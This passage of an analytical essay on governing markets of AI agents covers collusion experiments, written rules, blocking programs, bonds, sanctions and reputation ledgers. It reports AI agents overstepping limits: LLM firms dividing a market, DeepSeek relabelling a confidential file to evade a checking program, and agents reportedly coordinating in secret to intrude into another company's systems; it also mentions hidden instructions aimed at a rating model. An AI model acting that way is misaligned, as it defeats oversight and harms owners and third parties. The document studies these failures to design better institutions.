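The score also ignores prices. If each firm made 30 units of each product, prices would be 70, as high as if the firms had divided the market. Each firm would earn 1,500, still more than by competing. But neither firm would specialise or dominate, so the run would get a score of 0, which indicates no collusion, though the monitoring program might flag the similar outputs. No run scored 0 under any regime, so no pair of firms fully adopted this strategy. Over a longer period, fines for specialising could push firms towards it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

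### Better rules in a small settlement

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* put six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Two teams of three gathered wood, stone and gems for two building projects. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removed the agent that had delivered the least. An agent could therefore avoid removal by delivering more, or by attacking or robbing the others.

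The score for a settlement is

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*),

where *P* is the share of the building work completed, *V* the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* the frequency of attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so *V* can be at most one third and *S* at most 0.6. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Rules in the prompt | Work completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
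|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents, hoard, protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Seven rules found by evolutionary search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The search began with the sabotage rules. A language model repeatedly rewrote the best versions, using the scores of earlier versions as a guide. The most useful rule it found required an agent carrying material its team needed to deliver it immediately. Agents told to be helpful and honest spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts. One that was already carrying wood used its turn to announce where it had found the wood. Agents under the evolved rules spent 1 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts.

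Almost all of the gap between the last three rows comes from how much work the agents completed. The settlement with vague rules already had no attacks, and no run without a constitution tested whether the agents would have attacked each other otherwise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that specific instructions help agents work together, but much weaker evidence on whether a rule can restrain an agent that would gain by breaking it.

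The comparison with Claude is also less fair than it looks. The paper states that Claude knew the objective, but the printed prompt describes the game without mentioning the score. The search received that score after every attempt. The reported productivity of 91 per cent is also puzzling. With one removal every ten turns, the agents have 180 turns between them. At the stated rate of one unit per turn, they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units that the buildings need, or 60 per cent. Either the agents could collect material faster than the paper states, or the productivity figure is wrong.

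### When is a written rule enough?

The two experiments' results may differ because obedience conflicted with the agents' goals only in the market. In the settlement, an agent that delivered its wood promptly followed the rule, helped its team and improved its own chance of survival. In the market, a firm that obeyed the ban gave up about 356 of a possible 1,800 in profit each round, although both its prompt and the ban itself instructed it to maximise profit.

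A third experiment, in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), varied how many points an agent gave up by obeying. A planning agent had a confidential file and a job that needed a specialist. Using an outside specialist would earn it 10 points, but the file could leave the company only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised clean-up. Using the company's own specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the run. Without a rule in the prompt, the agent never broke the restriction when the company's own specialist earned it 10 points, but broke it in 21 per cent of runs when that specialist earned it 2.

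A short rule in the prompt reduced violations from 46 in 384 runs to 27. A detailed rule reduced them to zero, even when the inside option was worth only 2. The detailed rule specified that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and that the agent should use the inside specialist if one was available.

This partly supports the explanation based on how much agents lose by obeying. The agent could always ask for approval and earn 9 points, so obeying the rule never required giving up more than 1 point. But agents with the detailed rule averaged 6.2 points, compared with 7.5 without a rule, so they obeyed while giving up more than they had to.

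The kind of violation may also matter. Sending a file to another company is a single act, and the detailed rule described it precisely. Dividing a market takes many rounds, and each decision can look like ordinary business. Firm 1 has a good reason to make more of A, because A costs it less to make, and the ban did not specify how much specialisation was too much. Firms learned from the governance graph's notices when they had gone too far, so enforcement may have helped partly by explaining the rule.

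X's experiment was small and artificial. One agent made all the decisions in each run, and most of the models were inexpensive. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1 per cent, which would be too high for a market that handled a million confidential files.

### Blocking, fines and exclusion

Blocking a forbidden act (regimentation) doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to obey. X also tested a program that checked each action against the file's original restriction and any later approval. Agents tried to break the rule in 51 of 384 runs, and the program stopped them every time. In 44 of those 51 runs, the agent then finished the job in a permitted way.

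A weaker version of the program checked only the file's current label, which agents could change. It let through 22 violations, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2, although nobody had told the agents to look for a loophole. In one run, DeepSeek noticed that the restriction blocked sending the file to the more valuable outside specialist, so it relabelled the file and sent it.

The program had worked as designed. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), earlier electronic institutions also claimed that their guarantees held whatever happened inside the agents, but that claim rested on their architecture and, at most, formal verification. X's result shows why such systems need testing with agents that have something to gain. It also suggests combining a detailed rule in the prompt with the blocking program. Agents given that rule never attempted a violation, so a flaw in the program would have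 mattered less.

Fines suit violations that a program cannot identify in advance, but someone has to collect the fines. Exclusion requires no collection because it takes away future business. In the Cournot market, a suspension of five rounds would cost a firm over 7,000 in competitive profits, but an agent that is about to leave the market would lose little. Exclusion can also hurt customers. Suspending one of two firms leaves them with a single seller, which the ban on dividing the market was meant to prevent.

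Some rules can be enforced by giving access only to those who contribute. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes a scientific journal where the operators of AI agents earn credits when their agents review papers and use those credits to submit their own. An operator whose agents don't review runs out of credits and can't submit, so nobody has to prove that the agents shirked. Törnberg warns that such a system could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, so the reviews would also need to be checked.

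### How large does a bond have to be?

A bond solves the problem of collection, because the market already holds the money. As with the fines in the first section, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If an agent gains *g* by cheating on a job, and the market proves the cheating with probability *p* and keeps the bond *B*, cheating does not pay if

*pB* > *g*, or equivalently *B* > *g*/*p*.

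If an agent gains 100 by cheating and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the bond has to be more than 500 to make cheating unprofitable. With a bond of 600, the agent gains 100 each time it cheats and loses 600 one time in five, for an average loss of 20. With a bond of 400, it makes an average gain of 20.

The condition changes if an agent can cheat on many jobs at once. Suppose ten jobs share a single bond of 600, and an agent that cheats on all ten gains 1,000. The market has an 89 per cent chance of detecting at least one offence, so the agent loses 536 of the bond on average and makes an average profit of 464. The market therefore needs a separate bond for each job, or one that grows with the number of open jobs.

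For the importer in the first section, the main danger is that the payment agent keeps the $40,000. Theft on that scale is easy to notice. If the market could prove it 95 per cent of the time, a bond of just over $42,000 would be enough. At 5 per cent annual interest, tying it up for three days would cost about $17. A large payment firm could easily afford this, but a small one, however honest, might not have $42,000 to deposit.

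Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state essentially the same condition for their fines. Dividing the market completely is worth about 356 a round to each firm. The lowest fine is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of paying it is more than 56 per cent. The highest fine is the full 1,800, for which a chance of 20 per cent is enough. Because the warning is free, a firm could divide the market until it got one, behave until the warning expired, and start again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include such cycles among the loopholes that future tests should look for.

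### Wrongful convictions and the cost of punishing

Markets will sometimes punish honest agents by mistake. If this happens with probability *f* on each job, an honest agent loses *fB* on average. Cheating is then unprofitable only if

*B* > *g*/(*p* − *f*).

With the same gain of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, a 5 per cent risk of wrongful conviction raises the minimum bond from 500 to 667. An honest agent then loses an average of 33 per job to mistaken verdicts, so it will leave the market if it earns only 30 per job. A bond small enough to keep it in the market would be too small to deter cheats.

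Most convictions could also be wrong. If agents cheated on 50 of 1,000 jobs, the market would convict about 10 of the cheats and 48 honest agents, so more than four in five forfeited bonds would come from honest agents. Better evidence would help far more than larger bonds.

In the Cournot experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that they would miss some early collusion. But it is hard to say what would count as a false alarm in that market, because a firm that specialises because its costs favour one product can produce the same figures as one that deliberately leaves the other product to its rival.

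Detection costs money too. Suppose an inspection costs 2 and always reveals cheating. Inspecting 200 of 1,000 jobs would cost 400 and require bonds of more than 500. Inspecting only 50 would cost 100 and require bonds of more than 2,000. The second policy saves 300 on inspections but ties up four times as much of the agents' money. If inspectors sometimes condemn honest work, honest agents lose about the same amount on average under both policies, but under the second, mistakes affect a quarter as many agents and cost each of them four times as much.

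In the Cournot market, a program did the punishing at no cost to the firms. If agents have to punish each other by refusing to trade, the agent that refuses may lose a sale, while the whole market benefits from the deterrent. Each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is another social dilemma.

### Sanctions that agents can learn from

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists costly enforcement, failures of repair and punishment cascades among the likely failures of agent societies. A punishment cascade could start when agents mistake a justified refusal to trade for misconduct. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues wrote the position paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

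The paper argues that sanctions work only within an institution that makes them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and it does not call for more punishment. It proposes testing models together with the institutions they operate in, varying the enforcement and the ways of repairing a breach as well as the models. It sets out an agenda and has no experimental results, but the experiments above help to explain why those four properties matter.

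A sanction is interpretable if the agent can tell what it did wrong. An agent that can't tell may change the wrong behaviour or stop doing something useful. In X's experiment, agents whose actions were refused kept control of the job and could try another route, and most found one. *Where Reliability Lives* cites a similar result for SWE-agent, a system that writes software. SWE-agent performed worse when researchers removed a check that rejected invalid edits and explained the error.

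Proportional sanctions leave an offender with something to lose. An agent that forfeits its entire bond for a late report has no deposit left to lose if it then steals the payment. The top fine in the Cournot market has a similar weakness, because a firm that loses all of its profit earns nothing that round whatever it produces. Its only reason to change is that it might recover its standing. One GPT-5 Mini firm was still subject to the 100 per cent rate in round 25 and had no recent rounds of good conduct.

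Reversibility matters mainly because agents can be wrongly convicted. A market can return a bond or correct a ledger entry, but it cannot easily restore the customers an agent lost during a suspension. This is a reason to freeze a disputed bond until the appeal is over. Legitimacy also depends on appeals, which Törnberg argues must be independent because they may otherwise repeat the biases of the original decision.

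### Recognising the rules that apply

Even a well-designed sanction depends on the agent's ability to work out what the community expects of it. Researchers in law and computer science call this ability normative competence. A competent agent notices when others penalise it, connects the penalty with the act that caused it, and adjusts its behaviour. It can also predict how the community would judge an act that the written rules do not cover.

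The case for normative competence starts from the fact that no constitution can cover every situation. Suppose a market's rules tell agents not to deal with lawbreakers, and a lower court has just found one of the importer's suppliers guilty of not paying taxes. The supplier says it will appeal. A human buyer unsure whether the rule applies might ask a lawyer or see what other buyers do. One proposal would give agents a similar service to consult during a job. It would return rulings from a panel of people chosen by the community or, when there was no time for that, a prediction of the panel's decision.

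Such a service would also let agents learn rules without breaking them. If an agent can discover a rule only by being punished, even a very capable agent will break it first. In the Cournot market, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average.

Competence does not guarantee obedience. An agent that predicts punishment accurately also knows which violations will go unpunished, so greater competence could make a selfish agent harder to govern. DeepSeek, for example, understood the label-checking program well enough to get around it. The same researchers therefore distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They propose measuring compliance by counting the acts that the community would classify as punishable, whether or not anyone punishes them.

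They also want agents to help enforce the rules, for example by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. Today, such a firm risks losing customers who disapprove. If purchasing agents replaced those customers and considered only price and quality, the firm would have less reason to obey the courts.

An agent that learns what is acceptable by watching others can also learn the wrong thing. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on cybersecurity tests, found a way to communicate, developed shared conventions and divided up the work. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An agent good at picking up local norms could have learned from its peers that the intrusion was normal. To resist, it would have needed to know that the test's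 rules outranked the group's conventions, and to follow those rules even when most of the others did not.

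## What would a public reputation ledger have to record?

Fines, bonds and exclusion all require someone to know what an agent did. A reputation ledger would pass that knowledge on to agents that were not there. Suppose the payment agent from the first section takes the importer's job, and the $40,000 reaches the supplier a day late. A useful entry might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Reason for recording it |
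|---|---|---|
| Agent rated | The payment agent's registered number | Ratings from different customers have to end up under one name |
| Reporter | The importer's purchasing agent | Readers can discount a reporter that lies or has an interest |
| Task | Foreign transfer of $10,000 to $50,000, due in two days | An agent may be good at one job and bad at another |
| Proof of dealing | Reference number of the fee payment | It keeps out reports from agents that were never customers |
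| Outcome | The full amount arrived on the third day | Readers can check a fact more easily than "4 out of 5" |
| Context | The purchasing agent corrected the account number on the first day | It separates bad work from bad instructions |
| Date | 9 March 2026 | Readers can give old conduct less weight |
| Reply | The payment agent blames the late correction | The accused agent may know something the reporter left out |
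| Expiry or correction | Counts for half after six months; a ruling can correct it | Agents change, and reporters make mistakes |

Some of these fields are hard to fill in. For example, the payment agent might have passed the currency exchange to a subcontractor that caused the delay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) would hold the payment agent responsible for the whole job. The payment agent would check the subcontractor's work and sign a statement about it that the importer could inspect. The importer would therefore give the payment agent a bad rating, and the payment agent would give one to the subcontractor.

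Proof of dealing has limits too. A payment reference shows that money moved, but an owner with two accounts can pay itself. A ledger that requires proof will also record few refusals, because an agent that turns a customer away receives no payment. This removes part of the problem with image scoring, in which an honest agent's score falls when it refuses a known cheat. The honest agent still gives up the good rating it might have earned by serving the cheat.

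The context should let readers work out both parties' standing at the time. If the payment agent stopped the transfer because the purchasing agent had left earlier fees unpaid, readers need to see the purchasing agent's record as it stood that day to judge whether the decision was justified. Dated entries that nobody can overwrite make this possible.

### From entries to a score

An agent choosing among hundreds of payment services will not read every entry, so it needs a summary. The share of jobs that went well is a poor one, because it puts an agent with two good jobs out of two ahead of an agent with 98 out of 100. The Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, uses this formula instead:

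score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

where *r* is the number of good outcomes and *s* the number of bad ones. An agent with 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or 0.86. An agent with 2 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 3/4, or 0.75. The plain shares would have been 0.90 and 1.00, which puts the newcomer first.

The formula comes from treating the agent's chance of success, θ, as unknown. Before any evidence, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the probability of each value is proportional to θ^*r*(1 − θ)^*s*. This is a Beta distribution, and its average is the score. This is equivalent to starting every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

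Old outcomes can count for less. If a rating loses half its weight every *h* days, a rating that is *t* days old counts 2^(−*t*/*h*) times as much as a new one. With a half-life of 90 days, 18 good jobs from 180 days ago count as 4.5. If the agent has also failed twice today, its score is 5.5/8.5, or 0.65, compared with 0.86 without the decay.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and so does one with 50 good jobs and 50 bad ones. A ledger can therefore report a confidence level as well, and pull the score further towards 0.5 when confidence is low:

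confidence *c* = *n* / (*n* + *k*), and final score = *c* × score + (1 − *c*) × 0.5.

*n* is the total weight of the ratings after discounting, and *k* sets how much evidence a score requires. With *k* = 3, the agent with 20 fresh outcomes drops from 0.86 to 0.82, while the one with two drops from 0.75 to 0.60.

None of this accounts for how much was at stake in each job. An agent that makes 200 successful transfers of $10 and then steals $40,000 has a Beta score of 201/203, or 0.99. If the ledger records the size of each job, a reader can at least see that the one failure was far larger than the successes, or weight the outcomes by value.

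### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) describes Cairn, a public service where agents look up and rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn combines all of the refinements above. An agent scores each interaction from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), following written descriptions of each level. A rating based only on inspection counts half as much as one based on direct use. The agent can also record the task, its reasons, the kinds of failure it saw, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, cost and safety. Cairn has no field for proof of payment or for a reply from the rated agent.

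Agents are unlikely to write reviews if doing so takes much effort. Chard and colleagues therefore built an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a small language model reads each tool call and an excerpt of the result, then writes the rating. A dishonest service could hide instructions to that model in its output, so the add-on instructs the model to treat any such attempt as harm and score it 0.

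Cairn sets *k* at 3 and the half-life at only three days. The table applies Cairn's formulas to an agent that receives 18 perfect ratings and 2 ratings of zero on the same day, and none after that.

| Days since the ratings | Confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

By default, Cairn does not recommend anything with confidence below 0.3, so it would stop recommending this agent after about twelve days. The formulas also put small firms at a disadvantage. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day never scores above 0.72, because its older ratings fade about as fast as new ones arrive.

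Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with *k* increased to 5 and averaged the results over 100 runs. Simulated agents chose peers for jobs, found out whether the answers were right, and posted ratings. When raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average.

Agents that always gave wrong answers were easy to detect when the others chose partners at random. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed offenders and false alarms, was 1.00. It was 0.94 when agents favoured highly rated peers. But it fell to 0.07 when they used only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2, because nobody used the bad agents and so nobody gathered evidence against them. Bad agents do little damage if nobody uses them, so the more serious problem is that the filter shuts out honest newcomers.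 With *k* at 5, an agent needs at least two full ratings to pass the filter, and it can't get them if everyone filters.

Dishonest ratings did little harm to Cairn until they became common, and then it failed abruptly. In one test, where slanderers gave every peer a zero, Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a clear minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as slanderers approached half the population. An average behaves this way because, if a fraction *q* of the ratings are false zeros, a perfect agent averages 1 − *q*, which falls below the neutral 0.5 once *q* exceeds one half. Cairn also failed to detect colluding groups, whose members served each other well and rated all outsiders zero, once they were no longer a minority.

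The simulation also included camouflage, in which an agent works honestly for a while and then starts giving wrong answers. Cairn caught 95 per cent of these agents within the simulated period and caught the rest in longer runs. A caught agent got little work until its bad ratings faded. Others then hired it again, it failed them, and new ratings flagged it again.

In all of these tests, honest raters knew whether the answer was right. The importer would know that its money had not arrived, but it probably wouldn't know if the payment agent had skipped a security check on a transfer that happened to go well. The results are therefore too optimistic for work in which raters can't see some of the failures.

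Warnings can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues used descriptions of past tasks to search Cairn's real records, which held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The service that an agent had used appeared in the top five results 34 per cent of the time if most of its ratings were negative, and 72 per cent of the time otherwise. An agent that searches by task and finds no complaints therefore has little evidence that none exist.

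### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on compatible chains. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects customers' feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by a validator that repeats the job and loses a deposit if its verdict is wrong. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found no live validation registry on the three chains it studied up to 13 May 2026, so in practice the standard recorded only identities and feedback.

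Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, and successive versions of the ERC-8004 standard have stored different things there. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), recorded only that an agent had authorised a customer to rate it. The customer hosted the rating itself in a separate file. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, put a score from 0 to 100 on the chain but kept the authorisation, which the agent was expected to sign when it accepted a task. In the live version, anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate the agent, whether or not they have dealt with it. Requiring authorisation gave agents some control over who rated them, but it also tied each rating to an agreement between the agent and the customer.

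The live version spreads an entry over three places.

| Place | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract storage | The value, its number of decimal places, two labels, and whether the reporter has withdrawn it | Anyone, including other smart contracts |
| Event log | The address of the service, a link to a file and the file's digital fingerprint | People and ordinary software, but not smart contracts |
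| Linked file | Agent, reporter, time and value; optionally the task, the tool and proof of payment | Anyone, as long as someone hosts it |

Most of the fields that make an entry useful are therefore optional and off the chain. A smart contract that decides whether to release a payment can read an agent's ratings but not the evidence behind them. The fingerprint shows whether someone has altered the file, but it cannot restore a missing file. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents. Of the 2,144 with a link to a description, Liu could retrieve and read the file for only 72, and two of those files were offline when Liu went back to archive them.

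The value can be almost any number. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a third-party manual, encodes an uptime of 99.77 per cent as 9977 with two decimal places, and a response time of 560 milliseconds as 560. Labels are meant to tell readers what the number means, but nobody sets a scale for them. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum labelled "review", some apparently out of 5 and others out of 100. The median was 4, and the mean was 36.5, a figure that represents neither group.

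The standard leaves it to readers to turn the entries into a score. QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, written for the company's online directory of agents, gives 50 per cent of the weight to feedback, 20 to signs that the reviewers are genuine, and 15 each to validation and reliability. Where no validation registry exists, the formula redistributes that weight among the other components. It counts only feedback with values from 0 to 100 and labels that QuickNode has approved. Another website could apply different rules to the same entries and rank the agents differently. Competition between scorers may improve the formulas, but it also means that a public ledger alone does not give agents the shared opinion that the theory of reputation relies on.

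The reporter's address matters in any such formula. Liu counted 980 ratings from 197 addresses, one of which had posted 645. A reader who saw only the values would have mistaken one reporter for many. Xiong and colleagues later found signs of coordinated fake reviewers on all three chains.

An address does not always identify the party that did the business. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer describes company agents that pay through a regulated custodian. Because the custodian signs both the payment and the feedback, the history builds up under the custodian's key, and the company would lose that history if it switched custodians.

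### Credentials instead of one score

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats a ledger as only one way to implement reputation. An agent could build a spotless history on a ledger by accepting only easy jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a portfolio of signed credentials, each limited to one skill or kind of task. When a customer approves a job, it signs a receipt stating who did what, when and to what specification. A buyer could then search for agents with, for example, a credential in legal translation from an organisation it trusts.

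Suppose the payment agent has completed 90 domestic transfers without a fault, but three of its six foreign transfers went wrong. Its overall Beta score is 94/98, or 0.96. On foreign transfers alone, it scores 4/8, or 0.50, which is the figure the importer needs. But six transfers are weak evidence, and if the importer looked only at foreign transfers above $10,000 to one country, it might find no record at all. A ledger that keeps the task details lets each reader decide how finely to divide the record.

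A portfolio's owner can also leave out failures, as with the credentials in the first section. Tomašev and colleagues partly avoid this by adding each receipt to a permanent log. But customers issue receipts for successful jobs, so a failure might appear only as a missing receipt. Their framework would also put every agreement into a smart contract before work starts. Anyone could then compare the number of contracts with the number of receipts to see how many jobs had no recorded success.

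For some jobs, the ledger would record ratings of how the agent worked as well as the result, such as whether it followed safety procedures and explained its reasoning clearly. These ratings could reveal a payment agent that skipped its checks and got a good result by luck. They are less reliable when they depend on the agent's own explanation, because Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it.

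### Privacy

The importer might not want its competitors to learn which supplier it uses, what it pays or when it buys. An entry could replace the exact sum with a range, as in the example above, and the importer's name with a pseudonym. But if the same pseudonym appears on every entry, someone who links one purchase to the importer can trace the others. A new pseudonym for each purchase would prevent this, but readers could no longer tell whether several reports came from one reporter or many.

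Tomašev and colleagues mention two other options. A trusted service could examine the private records and publish only a signed, anonymised statement, but everyone would have to trust the service. Or the payment agent could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs take extra computing and suit tasks with an exact definition of success. For example, a proof could confirm that a payment matched an approved invoice, but not that the agent had been polite to the supplier.

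Permanent records make privacy mistakes hard to undo. Under Ethereum's specification, nobody can delete links and fingerprints from the chain. Personal details are safer in the linked file, which its host can delete, but deleting it also removes the evidence for the rating. Before releasing the dataset, Liu had to remove email addresses that some owners had published in their agents' service descriptions.

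### Forgetting

Cairn's three-day half-life makes sense for an online service that was down on Monday and working by Thursday. It would be far too short for theft. Ten reports of theft, each with a rating of zero, would give an agent a score of 0.18. Twelve days later, with no new ratings, the score would be 0.48, almost the same as a newcomer's.

If the payment agent normally earns $200 a day, stealing $40,000 becomes a loss only if the bad record keeps it out of work for more than 200 days. That suggests different half-lives for different kinds of failure, with records of slow service fading in days and records of proven dishonesty in years. The ledger doesn't need to fix these half-lives permanently. Cairn keeps every rating in its log and applies the discount only when it calculates a score, so a cautious buyer could recalculate with a longer half-life.

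A constitution should let offenders restore their reputations. If the ledger held every offense against them permanently, they could not do so and would be tempted to start again under a new name. The ledger could instead follow the standing rules, under which agents restore their reputations through good conduct rather than by waiting. A theft would then start to count less only after the agent had repaid the victim and completed some jobs under supervision.

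### Ratings that drift upward

Ratings can lose their value even if nobody means to deceive. A customer gains nothing by giving a low rating and may annoy an agent it will need again. Once most ratings are near the top, 80 out of 100 looks like a complaint, so a fairly satisfied customer gives 95.

Suppose a good agent deserves a rating of 0.9 and a mediocre one 0.6, but generous reporters move every rating halfway towards 1. The agents get 0.95 and 0.80, so the gap has halved. If reporters still disagree as much as before, a reader needs about four times as many ratings to tell the two agents apart.

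On all three chains that Xiong and colleagues studied, ratings cluster towards the upper end of the scale, with a spike at 100 on Ethereum. This doesn't prove that ratings are inflated, because the figures don't show whether the agents deserved them or whether ratings have risen over time. Inflated or not, some ratings can't help anyone choose an agent because they never vary. All 957 ratings under one label on the Base chain were 1.

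Recording facts, such as when the money arrived, gives raters less room to be generous. If the ledger has to record an opinion, Cairn's written descriptions of each score may help. Chard and colleagues had a language model use these descriptions to rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 73 per cent of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10 per cent below 0.35, so the ratings were not all high. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with the agents' popularity on the site.

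Ratings from a second model, made by another company, had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's ratings. The two sets differed most on comments of middling quality. This agreement suggests that the descriptions are clear enough to apply consistently, though two language models can share a bias. Judging a comment is also easier than judging a completed job.

### False entries in a permanent record

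A blockchain preserves false accusations as well as true ones. But because entries are permanent, the ledger's operator cannot quietly remove complaints about a favoured agent, and a reporter cannot deny having made one. If a reporter is found to have lied, readers can recalculate every score without that reporter's entries. For the agent with 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, if both bad reports were false, removing them would raise the Beta score from 0.86 to 0.95.

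A false rating has to be discovered before it can be corrected. ERC-8004 lets a reporter withdraw its own rating, which remains visible but no longer counts, and lets anyone attach a reply. Liu found no withdrawals among the 980 early ratings. A reply doesn't change the average that the contract calculates, so it helps a falsely accused agent only if people read it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose checking for false claims before money changes hands. The agent deposits a bond, and the job counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who loses the money. An error discovered after the period ends can still change the agent's reputation. Requiring a bond from customers discourages invented complaints, but it may also discourage small customers with genuine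 ones.

A market could also be more selective about what it records permanently. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a system in which software calculates reputations off the blockchain and records on it only major changes that follow from arbitration or an attack alert. Fewer unexamined accusations would then become permanent, but ordinary ratings would remain in a conventional database, where its operator could alter them.

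## Can a ledger withstand false identities and purchased ratings?

Even a carefully designed ledger is useful only if its names reliably identify the parties behind them. Suppose the payment agent steals the importer's $40,000 and the ledger records the theft permanently. The agent's owner can still register a new agent with a clean record, then register fifty fake customers to praise it. Using fake customers this way is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to build up or destroy reputations.

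### The price of a fresh start

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and take a new one. In their model, a large population pairs off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A fixed share of the players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see a complete and accurate history of every name.

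If names are permanent, full cooperation can be an equilibrium. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and they defect against anyone who broke them. If new names are free, this equilibrium fails, because a player can defect, get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

A cheat can always return under a new identity, so no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. Punishment can therefore hurt a cheat only if newcomers do worse than established players. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates even though the established player defects. The newcomer loses 1 and counts as established from then on.

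Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and, for simplicity, a player's partners are all established. A player that cheats gains 1 now, but has a 90 per cent chance of staying for the next round, when it will get −1 as a newcomer instead of 1. Its expected loss is 1.8, which is more than it gains by cheating. An honest newcomer loses 1 at first and can expect to gain about 9 afterwards, so joining is still worthwhile.

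The dues are wasteful, though. An established player and a newcomer get a total payoff of 1 instead of the 2 they could get by cooperating. If a tenth of the population is new, about 18 per cent of meetings are of this kind, and the market loses about 9 per cent of what full cooperation would produce.

Friedman and Resnick prove that if even a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than the dues do. A gentler rule, under which players distrust newcomers only in the round after an established player has cheated, would then help little. In a population of 10,000, an error rate of one in a thousand produces about ten defections a round, so newcomers would still face distrust almost all the time.

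### Why a ledger cannot count its members

Friedman and Resnick's public history is always accurate, but a real ledger consists largely of ratings, which false identities can also write. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a ledger cannot reliably determine by itself how many separate parties are behind its names. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) summarises his result as showing that Sybil attacks are always possible without central certification.

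Members of a network know each other only through messages, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. Even if the network made every name solve a computing puzzle, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary member could pass for a hundred members. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because false members can vouch for each other. A certifier can do better because it has evidence from outside the network, such as a passport or an entry in a company register.

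Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that if a ledger can't keep false identities out, no symmetric formula can stop them from affecting the scores, apart from trivial ones such as giving every agent the same score. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all names alike.

A cheat can exploit a symmetric formula by copying the whole market. Suppose the market has 100 agents. The cheat registers 100 new names, one for each agent, and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The ledger now contains the same pattern of ratings twice. A symmetric formula cannot distinguish the copied pattern from the real one, so it must give the copy of the best agent the same score as the original, even though the copy has never served a customer.

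This rules out plain averages and the Beta score. It also rules out formulas that give more weight to well-rated reviewers, because the cheat has also copied the reviewers' own ratings. A formula that also counts outside evidence, such as verified payments, may not be ruled out, because the cheat would have to reproduce that evidence too.

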